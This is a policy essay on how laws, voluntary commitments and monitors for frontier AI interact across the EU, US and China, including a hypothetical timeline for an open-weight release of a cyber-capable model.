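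## Do the layers strengthen or weaken one another?

Until governments agree on a treaty, the governance of frontier AI depends on laws, promises and monitors that different people put in place for different purposes. Sometimes one layer strengthens another, as when a law makes a promise enforceable or a monitor tells a regulator what a company did not disclose. But a promise can also take the place of a law, and a government can use a safety rule against a rival.

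### How one layer helps another

The EU's Code of Practice is the closest link between binding law and voluntary commitments. Companies that follow the Code can use it as evidence that they comply with the AI Act, which gives them a reason to sign. The Code also describes in detail what a competent risk assessment contains, so the AI Office can compare that description with the work of a developer that never signed. DeepSeek's policy covers almost the same four risks as the Code, so the Code may already influence developers that haven't signed it. The drawback is that the signatories' usual practice becomes the standard for other developers. If all the signatories run the same inadequate test, the Office will find it hard to demand a better one from an outsider.

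Disclosure laws help outside monitors. Meta published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, and the AI Safety Index's reviewers could then grade it. The reviewers can publicly judge the quality of frameworks that California can require large developers to publish. But much of what the law requires goes only to officials. Under the AI Act, the public sees a summary of the training data, while the technical documentation and incident reports go to the authorities. Regulators can also learn from the press, as the Commission did with some of the 2026 incidents.

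Civil-society groups also put pressure on regulators. In November 2026, three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to the European Council, where EU leaders meet, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with every further step the law allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They argued that such enforcement, together with checks on what providers declare, would benefit European companies.

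It is too early to see an effect, but an earlier dispute gives some idea of what such letters achieve. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Six days later, more than 50 organisations, including consumer and digital-rights groups, urged it not to delay (Kroet, 2025). The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models and gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, but other duties were delayed. For example, some organisations that use high-risk AI will not have to assess its effects on fundamental rights until December 2027, sixteen months after the original date. Each side got part of what it asked for, but neither can show that its letter was the reason.

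The Act also provides for an Advisory Forum in which companies and civil society advise the Commission. In April 2026 many groups protested that the Commission was slow to set it up (Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). By mid-November the forum had met twice and elected two co-chairs. One is the deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which signed both the April protest and the 2025 letter. The protest may have hurried the Commission, or the Commission may already have been setting up the forum. Either way, critics who used to write to the Commission from outside can now advise it formally.

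### How 10²⁶ FLOP spread

Lawmakers also borrow from each other. ChinaTalk traces the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to President Biden's executive order of 2023. The same number has since appeared in texts with quite different purposes:

| Text | What happens above 10²⁶ FLOP | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | The developer reports to the federal government | Rescinded |
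| US "AI Diffusion" rule, January 2025 | The developer needs a licence to export a closed model's weights | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer publishes and follows a safety framework | In force |
| China's draft export rules | The developer needs a licence to export the model's core technology | Draft |

The number therefore outlasted both federal texts that introduced it. China's Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice in drafting its rules. It did not mention this threshold specifically, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A common number lets developers count once and compare the result with several laws. It could also help American and Chinese negotiators, who would at least start with the same unit.

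Lawmakers who copied the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold from Biden's order also adopted a judgement about the models of 2023. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's draft treaty cites, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 took about 4×10²⁴ three years later. The largest Chinese models have used about five times that. So if 10²⁶ was the right threshold when Biden signed the order, a threshold for the same danger would now cover the Chinese developers that California's law leaves out. Mutual adjustment among lawmakers has spread the threshold, but nobody has been responsible for updating it.

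### Where one layer gets in another's way

Critics of voluntary commitments fear that governments accept them in place of legislation. The American commitments of 2023 were to last until regulation covered the same matters, and more than three years later Congress had passed no such law. The federal government has instead added voluntary arrangements. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes one that lets officials use classified tests to examine frontier models before release. Another is the September accord. The president also ordered the Justice Department to challenge the state laws. If that effort succeeded, Americans would lose enforceable state rules and be left with promises that nobody can enforce.

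Nobody knows whether Congress would have legislated if the companies had promised nothing. In California, the companies made promises first and the legislature then turned them into law, which is the opposite of what critics fear. A promise with no end date seems most likely to delay a law. The accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to legislate "over time", but this doesn't commit them to supporting any particular bill. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

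A related worry is forum shopping, in which developers and governments choose the least demanding body. There is better evidence of this among governments than among developers. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) recount how rich countries moved trade-related intellectual property issues from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite protests from poorer countries. Guey and colleagues similarly see China's World AI Cooperation Organization as a new institution that a dissatisfied state can use to contest the rules of existing ones.

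Cihon and colleagues offer only a hint that developers choose the forums that suit them. Leading companies joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but seemed less interested in UN forums. Meta fits the theory, having signed the White House accord but not the EU Code, while Microsoft did the reverse. Changing forums can also help, as when campaigners who had lost hope in the UN's slow weapons talks pursued a landmine ban elsewhere and secured a treaty.

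Companies complain more often about duplicated paperwork. The chief executives who wrote in July 2025 called the EU's rules "unclear, overlapping", but they did not measure the burden and had an interest in delay. If a large American developer has a serious incident on 1 February 2027, it has to tell New York within 72 hours, California by 16 February, and the European Commission under the AI Act. This is a nuisance, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford it, and most of the work is finding out what happened, which it has to do only once. Small groups that want to keep track of the rules or influence them may suffer more. Cihon and colleagues point out that simultaneous meetings in different parts of the world are expensive for civil society, so a fragmented system may lose some of its monitors.

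Security rivalry does more damage than any of these. China's Commerce Ministry says that its draft export rules are meant to ensure "safety and controllability", and some of the rules plausibly do. But the 40 technologies in the draft also include 12 for solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and solar technology raises no concern about loss of human control. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the same export-control catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a toolbox for exploiting other countries' dependence on Chinese technology.

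The draft would also restrict some safety tools. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy would need a licence. A foreign election authority that wanted the best Chinese deepfake detector might have to wait for Beijing's permission. A rule that protected people from dangerous AI would not normally make such detectors harder to buy.

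The June 2026 American restriction on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected more people. The European AI Forum, an industry group that wants Europe to build its own AI, says the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign experts on the models. It adds that officials disclosed neither the ban's legal basis nor how long it would last. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls the ban a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

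The directive gave allies a reason to want frontier models of their own, whatever it did for American security. By November, Finland and Estonia were asking the EU to invest in such models as a foundation of Europe's influence over AI, and to build an independent capacity to test models developed by others, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Better testing would strengthen the arrangement, but more developers at the frontier would make a weakest-link problem harder, because each new one would also have to be careful.

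### One body or many?

Conflicts like these lead some people to want a single international body for AI. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues wrote the standard comparison of centralized and fragmented governance, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements.

A single body has more power over its members and other institutions. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them. Advocates of an AI treaty that restricts trade with outsiders may face the same difficulty. One body also costs less than many and can more easily keep its policies consistent. The successful ozone treaty encouraged the use of chemicals that spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took almost three decades to correct this. No institution had authority over both the ozone and climate agreements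 to notice the conflict and settle it.

Large negotiations, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38%. A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left. A bad institution, once founded, can also block better ones, an outcome Cihon and colleagues consider worse than fragmentation.

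*From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that polycentric arrangements resist capture because anyone who wants to bend the rules has to win over many centres instead of one. It also predicts that many jurisdictions will find workable rules faster by trying different ones. Cihon and colleagues accept that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, but add that powerful companies can afford to send people to every forum, while their critics can't.

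Advocates of many centres also say that a fragmented system is robust, since one institution can fail while the rest carry on. This argument is weakest for the risks that worry frontier-AI specialists most. A regulator that is careless about petty fraud or bad medical advice does limited harm in other countries. But with a weakest-link danger, such as published model weights that help with cyberattacks, one failure is enough, and the other institutions can't undo it.

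Cihon and colleagues leave the question open and recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. Later researchers have mostly described these bodies as a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions for one subject with none above the others. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the term and predicts inconsistent laws and forum shopping. Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more than a hundred AI institutions that found little division of labour among them. This is evidence against the hope that they would organise themselves, because institutions that fill gaps would differ more in what they do.

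Chesterman thinks the whole debate gives too much attention to design and too little to power. He is reviewing a 2025 book by Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 comparison and is hopeful about fragmented governance. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" in the book and asks who "we" are. A handful of companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it, and a better arrangement of committees would not change that. In 2024 the UN's members committed themselves to keeping their digital laws in line with human rights, but the same document only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

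*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025), a preprint that lists no institutional affiliation, makes a more radical objection. In a regime complex, many institutions govern one subject, but Max sees commercial AI and military and intelligence AI as two separate subjects. Commercial AI has overlapping rules, made by people who meet, argue and mostly want similar things. Military and intelligence AI has only opposed camps, such as NATO and China, which hide their capabilities from each other and cannot verify each other's promises. Max argues that more institutions would not help there, because the rivals want incompatible things.

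Max is right that most of the layers described so far do not cover military programmes, but his two spheres are hard to keep apart. Mythos was a commercial model until the American government treated it as a strategic one, and Kimi K3 can write a company's software or attack it. Max allows for such struggles over the boundary, but he expects cooperation on commercial AI to survive them, as he says Europe's trade with Russia survived years of political crisis. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU gave up most of its Russian energy imports, so his example suggests that a serious enough conflict can end ordinary cooperation too.

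A historical example also counts against him. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. They were at least as hostile as Washington and Beijing are now, so secrecy between rivals can end. But they agreed through a bilateral treaty rather than overlapping institutions, which supports part of his argument.

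The EU backs the international oversight body that Finland and Norway suggested in September, and on 1 December several of its ministers called for a global agreement (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Washington opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Cihon and colleagues anticipated such a dispute in 2020, writing that "the problem may not be structural, but geopolitical".

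### A dangerous release, step by step

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an American company releases a closed model that is better at cyberattacks than any before it. On 1 March a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model that is just as good. The laboratory has signed none of the commitments, including the EU Code, and it trained the model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

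| | Binding rules | Voluntary commitments | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Beijing can refuse or delay; the EU can act only if it hears of the model | None apply to the laboratory | Can't test the weights |
| On the day | The EU can start to act against the model's sale and hosting in Europe | Hosts and cloud providers can refuse the model | Can download it and begin testing |
| After one month | The EU can demand documents and restrict commercial use | Closed developers can help defenders, or relax their own safeguards | Can publish test results |
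| After six months | The EU may be opening formal proceedings; Beijing can refuse the next model | Rivals may have published similar weights | Can grade the laboratory and track misuse |

Before the release, only the laboratory and its own government have much control. The interim rules already require registration of some exports, though Akin notes that which activities count is still unsettled. If the draft became final, the ministry could refuse to let the laboratory publish a model that writes and adapts malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure. Beijing is not known to have stopped any release. In a country without such rules, no authority could be counted on to act before publication.

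On 1 March the hosting sites have the best opportunity to act, but they may not know what they are hosting. Anyone with a fast connection can download the weights in less than an hour, and nobody can evaluate a model's cyber skills in that time. Altered copies would soon follow, since the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that thousands of variants of earlier models already circulate without safeguards.

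It is also unclear who would coordinate a response. In November 2026 Finland and Estonia were still asking for EU-wide measures for serious AI incidents. Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of its model, but deliberately publishing the weights might not count as such a case. The United States and China could use their new channel to send a warning, but neither is obliged to act on one.

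By 1 April the monitors know roughly what the model can do. Their results help hospitals and banks decide what to repair first, but attackers can also use them to choose a model. Meanwhile, the release has weakened the voluntary layer in ways that developers' own policies allow. OpenAI could now invoke its clause about less careful rivals. Under DeepSeek's levels, a model that would have needed committee approval in February may need only the ordinary safety assessments in April, because a stronger open-weight model now exists.

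The outcome then depends mostly on how quickly defenders finish repairs. If the lag is only two months and repairs take six, defenders are exposed for four months. If the Chinese laboratory had sold access to its model for a month before publishing the weights, monitors could have tested it and the exposure would have fallen to three months. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but nobody outside China could require such a delay.

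On 1 September the Commission may only be starting formal proceedings. In 2026 observers expected proceedings against OpenAI, which has an interest in cooperating, to begin no sooner than about five months after the attack on Hugging Face. By 1 September Beijing could stop the laboratory's next model, and chip controls might slow its training. But nobody could have acted on a copy running on a criminal's own computer at any point in those six months.

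### How it measures up to the conditions

Polycentric governance is thought to need centres that have real authority and adjust to one another, as well as monitoring, some shared rules and a way to settle conflicts. The present arrangement meets some of these conditions better than others.

Several governments have formal authority, but few have used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. By that standard, the clearest case of 2026 is the American directive that cut customers off from two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government used an export control rather than a safety law, and it did not disclose its reasons. The European Commission has wider published powers over models but had not publicly ordered any off the market by December.

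The centres adjust to one another more than a list of signatories would suggest. Legislatures copy companies' frameworks, China's ministry uses an American number, and DeepSeek uses European categories. Adjustment can raise standards, but it can also lower them, as OpenAI's clause and DeepSeek's levels would allow. Few of an AI developer's customers can see whether its safety tests were any good, whereas Lakewood could see how well the county swept its streets.

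Monitoring has improved the most. In September 2026 a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published its first brief, on that summer's incidents at OpenAI. Governments that share no agreement can at least start from the same account. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May and grasped its significance only after an audit in July. Outsiders will often need longer than the two months these engineers took.

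Elinor Ostrom's research on shared fisheries and forests suggests two further tests. Communities that managed these resources well usually punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely, and they nested small institutions inside larger ones. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for these features in shared AI resources such as data and computing pools. It finds that graduated sanctions are the rarest element and that nested arrangements last longest. Frontier governance is a different subject, but it shows a similar pattern. The EU can escalate gradually from friendly talks to fines. A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces bad publicity or nothing, and states dealing with one another soon have to choose between a protest and an export ban. Company frameworks are now nested inside Californian and European law, but no larger institution encloses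 California, the EU and China.

The arrangement therefore comes closest to failing outright when governments conflict. If the Commission used its powers under the AI Act to examine the weights of an American model just after the US government had forbidden access by any foreign national, the company would have to disobey one or the other. It could challenge the Commission in EU courts and the American ban in US courts, but no court could rule on both.
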